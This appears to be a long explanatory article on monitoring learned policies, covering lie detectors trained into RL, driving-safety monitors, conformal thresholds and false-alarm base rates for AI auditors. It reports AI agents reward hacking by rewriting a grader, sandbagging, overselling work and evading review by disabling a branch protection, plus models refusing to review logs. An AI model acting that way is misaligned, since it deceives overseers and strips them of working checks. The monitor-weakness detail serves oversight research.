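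Simulated reviewers preferred a lie to the truthful response about 73% of the time when the detector missed the lie, and about 12% of the time when the detector caught it. Their choices were used to train a reward model, which was then used to train the language model. A detector that missed many lies would therefore teach the model to tell more lies of the kind the detector missed.

When the detector caught 99% of lies in the training examples, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar but noisier decline with size. With less sensitive detectors, the trend was weaker or absent.

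These percentages are not miss rates. They give the share of all responses that are both deceptive and undetected:

undetected deception = share of responses that are deceptive × miss rate

Suppose 40% of the small model's responses were deceptive and the detector missed 85% of those, so that 34% of all its responses were undetected deception. If 14% of the large model's responses were deceptive and the detector missed all of them, undetected deception would have fallen by more than half, from 34% to 14%, even though the miss rate had risen to 100%. We can't tell from the headline figures alone whether the real miss rate rose or fell.

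Some evidence suggests that the larger models simply lied less. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that they were already less deceptive before reinforcement learning began. At the less sensitive settings, the larger reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly, which by itself should have led to more deception. The larger models' more honest starting point made up for this.

False alarms rose sharply when a lie detector was trained on data from a different dataset or from other models. In one test, detectors were set to catch 90% of lies. A detector trained on the same dataset as the language model flagged 0.3% of truthful responses from a Llama model and 1.9% from a Qwen model. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that detectors trained on other datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. In another test, a detector trained on text from other models flagged more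 than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's own truthful responses.

The errors were false alarms partly because the researchers reset the threshold to catch a chosen share of lies in the new data. With the old threshold, some of the errors might have been missed lies instead. A company can reset its threshold this way only if it has labelled examples of the new policy's failures.

### What could reconcile the results

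The studies measured different things, and they also differed in whether the monitor stayed the same across models. Zhou and colleagues used one verifier to check solutions from both weak and strong models, while Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a new detector for each model on that model's own internal activity. Detectors tended to be more accurate for larger models, perhaps because larger models represent truth and falsehood more distinctly. A monitor built from an older source policy does not improve with the agent in this way.

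The kind of failure also differed. In FAR.AI's examples, the facts that exposed a lie were always in the conversation, so the model had access to the truth when it lied, and its internal activity may carry signs of both. A model that overlooks a case in a probability problem has not worked out the right answer, so its activity may contain no sign of the truth. The same applies to a driving network that mistakes a trailer for open sky. Good results on detecting lies may therefore be little evidence that a monitor can detect honest mistakes.

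The pressure was probably weaker in the FAR.AI study as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept each model close to its starting point, with a target KL divergence of 0.15, while Gao and colleagues took best-of-n sampling to about 10 nats. The two figures are not directly comparable, because different methods can do very different amounts of optimisation at the same divergence. But a tight limit leaves less room to exploit a monitor's weaknesses. The lie detector also had no direct role in reinforcement learning, because it affected only which reviewer judged each training example.

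### An experiment to separate the causes

To separate the causes, researchers could give problems with checkable answers to models of several sizes from one family. They would train a monitor on the smallest model's solutions, then keep the monitor and its threshold fixed. The monitor would have to read the solutions, because a detector fitted to one model's internal activity would not work on a model of a different size.

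They would then train two versions of each model, rewarding one for correct answers and the other for the monitor's approval, and save both at several points in training. For each saved version, they would report its error rate and the share of its errors that the monitor missed, on problems that every version sometimes got wrong. Reporting both figures would prevent a fall in errors from hiding a rise in the share missed.

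If misses rose with model size even among the versions trained on correct answers, greater ability alone would be making failures harder to recognise. If misses rose only among the versions trained on the monitor's approval, the pressure to win that approval would be the main cause. If they also rose faster in the larger of those versions, stronger agents would be exploiting the monitor more effectively, contrary to what Gao and colleagues saw with their two policies.

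In a second round, the researchers would test FAR.AI's favourable trend by fitting a new monitor to each model with the same number of labelled examples. They could run both rounds once with honest mistakes and once with lies. If the new monitors kept the miss rate down for lies but not for mistakes, the kind of failure would mainly explain the difference between the studies. If the new monitors kept it down for both, the fixed monitor would be the more likely explanation for the rising misses that Zhou and colleagues found.

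## Can new data from the supervised policy restore the monitor?

Fitting a new monitor to each model requires data from that model, which researchers call on-policy data. The driving company can get plenty of it, because every trip the network drives, in simulation or with a person ready to brake, adds cases that the experts never produced. The company can use these cases to move the monitor's threshold, retrain the monitor on labelled cases, or choose something better for it to measure. These repairs need different data and fix different errors.

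### Moving the threshold with safe driving

The Mahalanobis monitor, which scored cars by how far their speed and gap were from the experts' average, flagged 1% of the experts' cases but about 61% of the network's safe ones. The company can fix this without any examples of hazards by raising the threshold from 9.21 to about 31, so that the monitor flags only 1% of the network's driving too.

Updating the monitor with new data may cause it to miss failures. For example, a car travelling at 21 metres per second with a gap of 24 metres scores 23, which used to trigger an alarm and no longer does. This change removes a false alarm if the network can handle that speed and gap, but creates a miss if it can't, and the company can't tell which from recordings of safe driving.

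The company could instead keep the old threshold and refit the monitor to the network's own safe driving. The same car then scores only 2.8, while a car at the experts' average speed and gap scores 10 and sets off an alarm. The false alarm rate returns to 1%, but the monitor now scores driving by how far it departs from the network's habits, including any bad ones.

### Setting the threshold with 99 hazards

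To control misses, the company has to set the threshold using hazardous cases. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) shows how to do this with few examples.

Suppose the company has 99 hazardous cases from the network and wants to miss at most 5% of future ones. It scores all 99 with the monitor and sets the alarm to go off at the fifth-lowest score or above. If a new hazard's score is ranked with the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, leaving ties aside. The monitor misses the new hazard only if it ranks in the bottom five, so the chance of a miss is 5%.

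*Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) gives the general rule. The threshold that covers a share 1 − α of new scores is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉th smallest of n old scores, where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, this is the 95th. The company wants to catch high scores, so it counts from the top instead, and the 95th from the top is the fifth from the bottom. For a 5% target it needs at least 19 hazards, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the lowest score.

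The argument assumes that the old hazards and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. This assumption fails if the experts' hazards came from tiredness and the network's come from pale trailers. The 99 cases therefore have to come from the network, in the conditions where the company will use it.

Even then, the 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 hazards that the company might have collected. For any one set, the true miss rate would usually lie between 2% and 10%. Luo and colleagues add that misses may come in clusters. Clustering matters little to a driver who will face one dangerous moment in a lifetime, but it matters more to a company with a large fleet, because many of its cars could fail at once.

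The method also doesn't limit the false alarm rate. If the fifth-lowest score among the hazards is about the same as the score of an ordinary drive down an empty road, the monitor will flag most ordinary drives. In Luo and colleagues' tests on driver warnings and robotic grasping, false alarms were often below 1%, but they rose with a less informative score, even though the miss rate still met its target. Reducing both errors requires a score that ranks hazards above ordinary cases more reliably.

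### When alarms change what happens next

Once a monitor can brake, its alarms affect which situations the car meets next. Suppose the company records the network driving alone, calibrates a monitor on those recordings and switches it on. If the monitor stops the car in a fast lane, the network has to pull away from a standstill among moving traffic, which it never did in the recordings. Although the network is unchanged, the policy driving the car is now the network and the monitor together.

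*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) accounts for this effect in a bound. Model predictive control (MPC) plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The paper's version also always keeps a fallback plan that works without the camera, such as landing a drone or braking an aircraft to a stop, and switches to it when an alarm sounds. Keeping this plan available changes behaviour even without an alarm. In one simulation, a drone slowed down before a road until it found a way to cross and still be able to land safely.

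The monitor should raise an alarm before or at the first fault, when the camera-based estimate of position becomes too inaccurate for the controller. Its miss rate satisfies:

miss rate ≤ δ + 1/(m + 1) + TV(P, Q)

Here δ is the chosen tolerance, m is the number of faults in the calibration data, and TV is the total variation distance between the faults in those data (P) and the faults that occur in use (Q). With 99 faults, a tolerance of 4% and no difference between P and Q, the bound is 5%. If the distance is 0.3, the bound is 35%. Sinha and colleagues note that nobody can bound the distance tightly without further assumptions.

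They reduce the distance to zero by collecting the calibration data with the same controller and a perfect monitor, which has access to the true position and triggers the fallback at the first real fault. Until that fault, the controller behaves as it will in use. The real monitor might raise an alarm earlier, but an early alarm cannot cause a miss. This assumes that the environment does not change between calibration and use.

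They tested this on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. Its vision network had learned from 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and the tests added rain, snow and darkness. After calibration on 100 runs, the monitor's miss rate stayed within the bound over 900 new ones, and false alarms were close to zero for tolerances down to about 5%. With a tolerance of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the monitor stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. By that standard, fewer than a fifth of the stops were unnecessary, though the vision network may have been wrong in those runs too.

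The environment differed from the one the vision network was trained in, but calibration and testing used the same controller and the same mix of weather. A new controller would need new calibration runs, with a record of when faults occurred. A simulator provides that record automatically. On a real road, the company might rely on a safety driver's interventions, but people intervene when they become worried, which may be well before or after the first fault.

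### DAgger for a monitor

Retraining can do more than a new threshold because it can change which cases score higher than others. The standard recipe comes from Ross and colleagues, who designed it for learners like their Super Mario player, which got stuck in places its teacher never went. They call it DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. An expert performs the task, and a learner trains on the recordings.
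2. The learner performs the task, and researchers record the situations it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
4. The researchers add the labels to all the earlier data, train a new learner, and return to step 2.

After the last round, Ross and colleagues keep the version that does best on validation data. The expert can share control in the early rounds, because a poor learner reaches situations that later versions will never encounter. They prove that at least one version will imitate the expert well in the situations it reaches itself, given enough data in each round and a number of rounds roughly proportional to the task's length.

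To apply this to a monitor, the company would let the network drive, have experts mark each case as safe or hazardous, retrain the monitor on old and new cases together, and repeat. If the monitor only watches and the network never changes, one large round might be enough. The company would need more rounds if the monitor can brake or if engineers update the network, because either changes which cases arise.

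The expert's job also differs from the one in DAgger, where the expert says what they would do in a situation, which a good driver can nearly always do. To label data for the monitor, the expert must judge whether a situation is dangerous with the network driving, and this requires knowing what the network can do. Suppose the network makes 1,000 merges into tight gaps, of which 10 are hazardous, and the experts mark 300 as hazardous, including 9 of the 10. A monitor that learns their labels perfectly will raise 291 false alarms and miss one hazard. Labels based on outcomes in simulation would help, but having the experts label more merges in the same way will not.

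*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar loop for robot arms. A person watched the whole first round and took over whenever the robot seemed about to fail. The researchers used the moments just before each takeover as failure examples for a classifier, which they retrained along with the robot's policy after every round. In later rounds, the monitor called the person only when it predicted trouble. The policy changed between rounds while the tasks stayed the same, and the monitor had new data each time.

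Between the second and third rounds, the robot and human together succeeded more often on all four tasks. On packing coffee pods, for example, their success rate rose from 83.5% to 92.5%. The policy improved at the same time as the monitor, so the rise can't be credited to the monitor alone. A separate test compared the steps the monitor flagged with those where a watching human stepped in. The overlap, measured as the steps both marked divided by the steps either marked, was 0.21 to 0.32. If each marked 20 steps and 9 were the same, the overlap would be 0.29. Three rival monitors, none of which had learned from human takeovers in this way, scored between 0.04 and 0.20.

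Only one person labeled each task, so the classifier may have learned that person's level of caution. After the first round, the person mainly checked cases the monitor flagged, so a danger that the monitor missed and that caused no visible failure added no label to the next round.

### Measuring something else

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built a robot monitor called Sentinel using only a description of the task and successful runs of the policy it would watch. The policy plans several moves ahead, carries out the first few and plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. One part of Sentinel, STAC, adds up how much the overlapping parts differ. A robot whose plans keep switching between different sides of an obstacle gets a high total. The other part, a general vision-language model, judges from video whether the robot is making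 progress, which can catch a robot that steadily does the wrong thing.

On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all 10 failed runs and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs. STAC alone caught eight of the failures, and the vision-language model alone caught nine. With so few failures, a monitor that misses a quarter of them on average would still catch all 10 about 6% of the time. Agia and colleagues set STAC's threshold for this test from 10 successful runs, and by the rank rule, 10 runs cannot guarantee a false alarm rate below 1 in 11.

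The effect of the choice of measurement is clearer in a simulated task in which two robots close a box. Every detector that needed a threshold got it from the same kind of data, 50 successful runs by the policy. The researchers then changed the size and shape of the boxes, which altered the environment but not the policy. The table compares STAC and Sentinel with a novelty detector that measures how closely the robot's observations resemble those from the successful runs.

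| Detector | False alarms, familiar boxes | False alarms, changed boxes | Failures caught, changed boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of observations (CLIP features) | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Consistency of plans (STAC) | 6% | 7% | 99% |
| Sentinel | 14% | 10% | 100% |

The novelty detector flagged every successful run with a changed box, even though its reference data came from the policy it was monitoring. STAC's false alarm rate hardly changed, because a robot that can handle an unfamiliar box still makes consistent plans.

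These were mostly failures in which the robot behaved erratically. Where it mainly failed by steadily doing the wrong thing, STAC caught 44% of failures. Sentinel caught 93%, but with seven percentage points more false alarms. Agia and colleagues prove a limit on STAC's false alarms for new successful runs like those used to set the threshold. They prove no such limit on missed failures, which they note would require data from failed runs.

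### Retraining a safety certificate

In principle, a barrier certificate gives a proof of safety that a monitor can check as the system runs. It assigns each state a number that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. If many runs start at 0.05, their average value can never exceed 0.05, so at most 5% of them can ever reach an unsafe state. When a neural network learns the certificate from data, the third condition may fail in some states, or stop holding after something changes.

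The monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* tests that third condition. It accumulates evidence by multiplication as the number rises during a run, and raises an alarm when the evidence passes a limit. Under the study's definition, an alarm is false only if the certificate is still valid, so an alarm in a run that stays safe may be correct. The table gives the rate of all alarms, rather than false alarms, and the rate of runs that left the safe region.

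| Test | Retrained or corrected | Runs with an alarm, before and after | Unsafe runs: no stop, stop on alarm, after update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated oscillator with a new disturbance | Certificate | 47.3%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Simulated oscillator with a flawed certificate | Certificate and policy | 46.7%, 0% | 42.9%, 22.7%, 0.04% |
| Simulated robot arm with injected faults | Policy only | 76.1%, 18.3% | 46.1%, 10.6%, 0.6% |

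The first test changed only the environment. None of the million runs became unsafe, so none of the alarms were needed for safety. Retraining the certificate removed all of them, but because there were no hazards, the test cannot show whether retraining made the monitor more or less likely to miss one.

The second test offers some evidence on misses. Nothing had changed in this test, but the certificate was wrong from the start. Stopping on an alarm prevented just under half of the unsafe runs. After the researchers retrained the policy and the certificate together, only about 400 of a million runs (0.04%) were unsafe, but the monitor raised no alarms and so missed all of them. The system was far safer than before, but the improvement came from the policy.

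The robot arm used a fixed general-purpose policy. The researchers rotated its commands or pushed its hand in 180 runs, and the arm left the safe workspace in 83 of them. When the robot stopped on an alarm, it still left in 19. Many of the escapes took only 35 to 39 steps, too few for the evidence to build up. The monitor raised alarms in 137 of the 180 runs, so at least 54 of the runs it flagged would have stayed inside anyway. Most of these were already failing at their task, but some were not. Under a gentle push of 10 newtons, the monitor flagged 15 of 30 runs, none of which left the workspace, and stopping reduced the number of completed tasks from 12 to 10.

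The researchers then used a few recorded runs to correct the policy's commands and left the certificate unchanged. Unsafe runs fell to one in 180, and completed tasks rose to 101, from 12 without the stop. Using on-policy data to correct the agent rather than the monitor may often be better, but it produces another policy that the monitor has to oversee.

### Training on a model's own lies

Researchers had suspected that lie detectors transfer badly because they are trained on lies the monitored model would not have told. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested this by collecting lies from the models themselves. They asked a model a question neutrally, then again under pressure (for example, while it played a company's spokesman), and looked for answers that contradicted its stated belief. GPT-5 then checked these candidate lies against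 the facts.

In one experiment, Gemma-3 models were trained on half of the types of lie to say whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 60% to 95% on those types, but reached only 70% to 75% on the others, barely better than asking a model without this training. The policy was the same throughout, and only the type of lie changed. AUROC covers every possible threshold, so recalibrating the threshold would not have closed the gap.

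More data of the same sort did not help, as most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. Combining several types of lie did not improve detection of the types left out, even though the data came from the model being monitored. Detectors transferred best between similar-looking lies. One trained on models denying that they could produce text drawings did well on models deliberately playing bad chess, since both involve a pretended inability, but detectors trained on other kinds of lie rarely recognised such pretence. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors had learned surface features of each setting.

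Some of the shortfall may come from the labels. GPT-5's check changed about a quarter of them, and it is debatable whether a model that gives in to a user's opinion is lying. The training was also light, adjusting only a small part of the model, and other methods might transfer better. Qwen3-235B, a larger model, detected its own lies with an AUROC of 98% to 99% when simply asked, without any special training, though these were not the same lies that Gemma had told.

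### Plenty of safe driving, few hazards

If each case lasts five seconds, 14 hours of the network's driving provides about 10,000 safe cases, enough to set a threshold that flags 1% of them. Collecting the 99 hazards in the conformal example would take about 138 hours, and the most common kinds would make up the majority. The company would need about 30 million cases, or nearly 42,000 hours, to have a 95% chance of recording even one hazard of a kind that occurs once in 10 million cases. Staged hazards and simulated faults can reduce the time needed, but only for dangers that somebody has thought of.

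The company can at least protect the coverage it already has. It should keep its examples of old hazards and run them through the repaired monitor. If a higher threshold now makes the monitor miss the tired driver's lane drift, this test will show it. DAgger also keeps all its earlier data, but uses it for training.

Hazards that reviewers don't recognise are worse than hazards they never record, because reviewers file them as safe. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations made most others in that language look ordinary to a novelty detector. Filing 20 unrecognised hazards as safe might do the same for later hazards of their kind, and the company would see only that its monitor was raising fewer alerts.

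## How many false alarms can an overseer afford?

Someone has to deal with every alarm a monitor raises. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate can give reviewers a useful shortlist in one setting and overwhelm them in another, even if it misses hazards at the same rate in both. Much of the difference comes from how common hazards are, and the rest comes from what an alarm sets off, which might be a review, an emergency stop or sudden braking.

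### Why most alarms about rare hazards are false

Prevalence is the share of all cases that are hazardous. With prevalence h, coverage c and false alarm rate f, the earlier formula for novelty detectors works for any monitor:

share of alarms that are real = hc / (hc + (1 − h)f)

The table shows how a monitor with 98% coverage and a 5% false alarm rate would handle ten million cases at two levels of prevalence, and how the results would change if a new policy doubled the false alarm rate.

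| Prevalence | False alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 196,000 | 490,000 | 29% |
| 2% | 10% | 196,000 | 980,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 98 | 499,995 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 98 | 999,990 | 0.01% |

With a 5% false alarm rate, reviewers find a real problem in two of every seven alarms if the prevalence of problems is 2%. If the prevalence is 1 in 100,000, they review about 5,100 false alarms for each real problem they find.

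Stefan Axelsson made this point about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Denning had proposed searching audit records for abnormal use, and Axelsson calculated what share of the resulting alarms would be real. He imagined a site that logs a million records a day, of which 20 belong to break-ins. If a detector catches all 20 but also flags 1 in 1,000 of the other records, only about 2% of its alarms are real. For two-thirds to be real, its false alarm rate has to be about 1 in 100,000. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector's performance.

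Doubling the false alarm rate can also lower coverage in practice. At 2% prevalence, it raises the total number of alarms from 686,000 to 1,176,000. If the company has just enough reviewers for 686,000 alarms, and they cannot tell which alarms are more urgent, they will review only 58% of the new total. They will then find about 114,000 of the 200,000 hazards, or 57%, even though the monitor still flags 98% of them.

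A safer policy makes alarms less reliable too. If the new policy halves the hazards and the false alarm rate stays at 5%, the share of alarms that are real also falls to about 17%. Reviewers then check more false alarms for each hazard they find, although there are fewer hazards to miss.

### How common is serious misbehaviour?

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce measured how often coding agents oversold their work or evaded monitoring in 8,600 real sessions. An agent oversells when it presents its work as more complete or better tested than the evidence supports. It evades monitoring when it weakens a check on its work without the user's permission. For example, one agent removed the review requirement on a project's main branch, merged its own code, then restored the requirement.

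| Severe cases | Public SWE-chat dataset | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Claude Opus 5 labelled the sessions by following a written rubric for each behaviour. A case counted as severe if the misbehaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into production. Another model drafted the rubrics, and the researchers rewrote them by hand where necessary. They tried the rubrics on 100 random sessions, spot-checked the severe cases and compared the results with a small hand-labelled set. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against each severe label, and revised the rubrics after reviewing the disagreements.

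The prevalence figures therefore come from a monitor that makes errors. If Opus 5 wrongly flagged 1% of innocent sessions, that alone would explain about half of the 1.9%. The near-zero results from Transluce's own sessions suggest that Opus 5's false alarm rate was much lower there, but the public sessions came from other users and projects, where the rate could differ. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user had written explicit review rules that the agents could break. The researchers may also have left out some real severe cases, because they counted only those that the transcript alone could prove.

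The difference between the public sessions and Transluce's own matters when choosing a monitor. If a monitor caught 98% of severe overselling and had a 5% false alarm rate, about 26% of its alarms would be real in the public sessions, and about 2% in Transluce's own.

### AI auditors reading agent logs

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested language models as auditors of other models' work. They used logs from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of leading models attempting its test tasks. In October 2025, METR's human reviewers labelled some of these logs for misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson gave the logs to two auditors from METR's original study, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and to three newer models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

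OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that, at a 5% false alarm rate, the best auditors caught 98% of the reward hacking and 71% to 81% of the sandbagging. It also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, which means 40% of alarms were real. A monitor that catches 98% of misbehaviour at a 5% false alarm rate would reach that 40% only if about 3.3% of the logs contained misbehaviour.

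Some of the cases were easy. In one, OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that graded its work so that every submission would pass, and said so in its reasoning. Every auditor recognised this as reward hacking. The sandbagging was mostly staged, with researchers telling a model to sabotage a task and then deleting the instruction from its reasoning, so spontaneous sandbagging might look different.

The study varied the monitor and kept the agents' logs the same, so it did not test monitors on a new policy. The newest monitors were also more advanced than the agents they reviewed, the reverse of a weak overseer watching a stronger agent. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the logs when given a prompt close to METR's original. An operator who switched to one of them without checking could end up with no monitoring.

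Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate does not require anyone to sort the real alarms from the false ones. If the operator knows the auditor's error rates, then:

prevalence = (share flagged − f) / (c − f)

In the 2% example, the monitor flags 6.86% of cases, and (0.0686 − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05) recovers the correct 2%. But suppose a new policy doubles the false alarm rate to 10% without the operator knowing. The monitor now flags 11.76% of cases, and the same calculation gives 7.3%. The operator would think that hazards had more than tripled when their number had not changed. An imperfect monitor is therefore useful for estimating prevalence only if someone measures its error rates again on the new policy.

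### Adding a second stage

Overseers usually handle many alarms by screening every case with a check that takes little compute and examining only the flagged cases more closely. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a system for the company's internal agents. It starts with probes that read a model's internal activity. A model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation form further layers, and people respond to what these find.

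Suppose the second and third stages each pass on 90% of the real alarms they receive and 2% of the false ones. The table again starts with ten million cases and the monitor that has a 5% false alarm rate.

| After | Coverage | Real and false alarms, 2% prevalence | Real and false alarms, 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 98% | 196,000 and 490,000 (29% real) | 98 and 499,995 (0.02% real) |
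| Second stage | 88% | 176,400 and 9,800 (95% real) | 88 and 10,000 (0.9% real) |
| Third stage | 79% | 158,760 and 196 (99.9% real) | 79 and 200 (28% real) |

The second stage helps greatly at both prevalence levels. The third is valuable when hazards are rare, because without it more than 99% of the remaining alarms are false. At 2% prevalence, it does more harm than good, since it removes about 9,600 false alarms but discards 17,640 real ones.

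No later stage can recover a hazard that the first stage missed. Suppose a new policy reduces the first stage's coverage from 98% to 60%. At 2% prevalence, the first two stages together then miss 92,000 hazards instead of 23,600. But the share of alarms reaching the reviewers that are real falls only from 95% to 92%, so the system looks almost as good to them as before.

The second stage's 2% false positive rate in this example also has to hold for the false alarms that the first stage passes on, which are harder to dismiss than ordinary cases. If both stages react to unfamiliar inputs, the second will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. For example, two novelty detectors might both flag harmless conversations in Swahili. If the second stage passed on 40% of false alarms instead of 2%, only 47% of the remaining alarms would be real at 2% prevalence.

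Later stages can also lead reviewers to discount a real alarm. During METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, one AI analyst did not clearly identify an agent's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, Semafor reported. Some failures may never reach a second stage because the first stage covers only one case at a time. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that some violations are visible only when an auditor analyses several records together.

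Published figures rarely cover a whole pipeline. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those flags pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything its employees have flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure an earlier monitor's miss rate on open-ended real traffic.

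### Reviews, stops and sudden braking

If reviewers look at recorded drives the next morning, a false alarm only takes up their time. At 1 in 100,000, an alarm has a 0.02% chance of being real. If reviewing a real alarm prevents a $1 million accident, each review is worth about $196 on average. That justifies a $10 review but not a $300 one, and some reviews cost that much. METR spent about $400,000 on AI analysis of the Hugging Face incident, which left around 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. That is about $300 per transcript, although some of the money went on other files.

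An overseer can tolerate far fewer false alarms from a monitor that applies the brakes. If each case lasts five seconds, a 5% false alarm rate means 36 unnecessary stops per hour of driving. In the original driving example, with 100 hazards in 100,000 cases, a monitor with that false alarm rate and 98% coverage would make 51 unnecessary stops for every necessary one. If one in 51 unnecessary stops caused a crash as bad as the one a necessary stop prevents, the monitor would do as much harm as good. If only 1 case in 100,000 were a hazard, one such crash in 5,100 unnecessary stops would be enough. Each time a new policy doubles the false alarm rate, the company can tolerate only half as many crashes per unnecessary stop.

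Stopping a robot usually falls between the two. An arm at a workbench can often pause safely, leaving some work unfinished, as in the earlier robot-arm experiment. A drone or a surgical robot may have no safe way to stop at once, so a false alarm can create a hazard.

### What frequent false alarms do to people

These calculations assume that a reviewer gives every alarm the same attention. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton tested this in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995). Volunteers worked on another task while alarms went off, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. About nine in ten volunteers matched their response rate to the share of real alarms, at least roughly. If 29% of alarms were real, and reviewers responded to 29% of them without being able to tell which were real, a monitor with 98% coverage would lead to action on only 28%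 of hazards.

Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses in a children's hospital for *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (2015). On the ordinary ward, 99% of the clinical alarms needed no action. These nurses, too, responded more slowly when they had recently had more such alarms. The study was observational, so busy shifts may have caused both the extra alarms and some of the delay.

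People can also miss a real problem they are looking for. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. Reading an agent's log is a different task, so these numbers may not carry over. But in the 1 in 100,000 example, only 0.9% of alarms are real after the second stage. If reviewers missed 30% of those real cases, overall coverage would fall from 88% to 62%.

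### Whether to accept many alarms

The case for accepting many alarms depends on the earlier point that a wasted review does much less harm than an accident. AI reviewers don't get bored, and a company can run more of them when alarms increase. Even an alarm that nobody reads in time leaves a record that investigators can use later.

Critics reply that this counts the burden of each alarm separately, although the same reviewers must handle them all. A thousand extra false alarms can delay the response to a real one or lead people to dismiss it. AI reviewers reduce the workload, but they also miss some problems themselves, and METR found that its AI analysts sometimes adopted the perspective of the agents they were investigating. The critics' argument is strongest when a person must act within seconds, and weaker for recorded cases that several AI reviewers can examine first.

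An operator can work out how many false alarms are manageable from the number of reviewers available. Ten people who each handle 50 alarms a day can review 500. If the agent produces a million cases a day, the reviewers can check at most 0.05% of them, including both real and false alarms. If 1 in 100,000 cases is a hazard, there are about 10 hazards a day, which leaves room for about 490 false alarms. If 2% of cases are hazards, there are 20,000 a day, and even a monitor that never raised a false alarm would overwhelm the reviewers. The operator would then do better to correct the agent or limit what it can do than to adjust the monitor's threshold.
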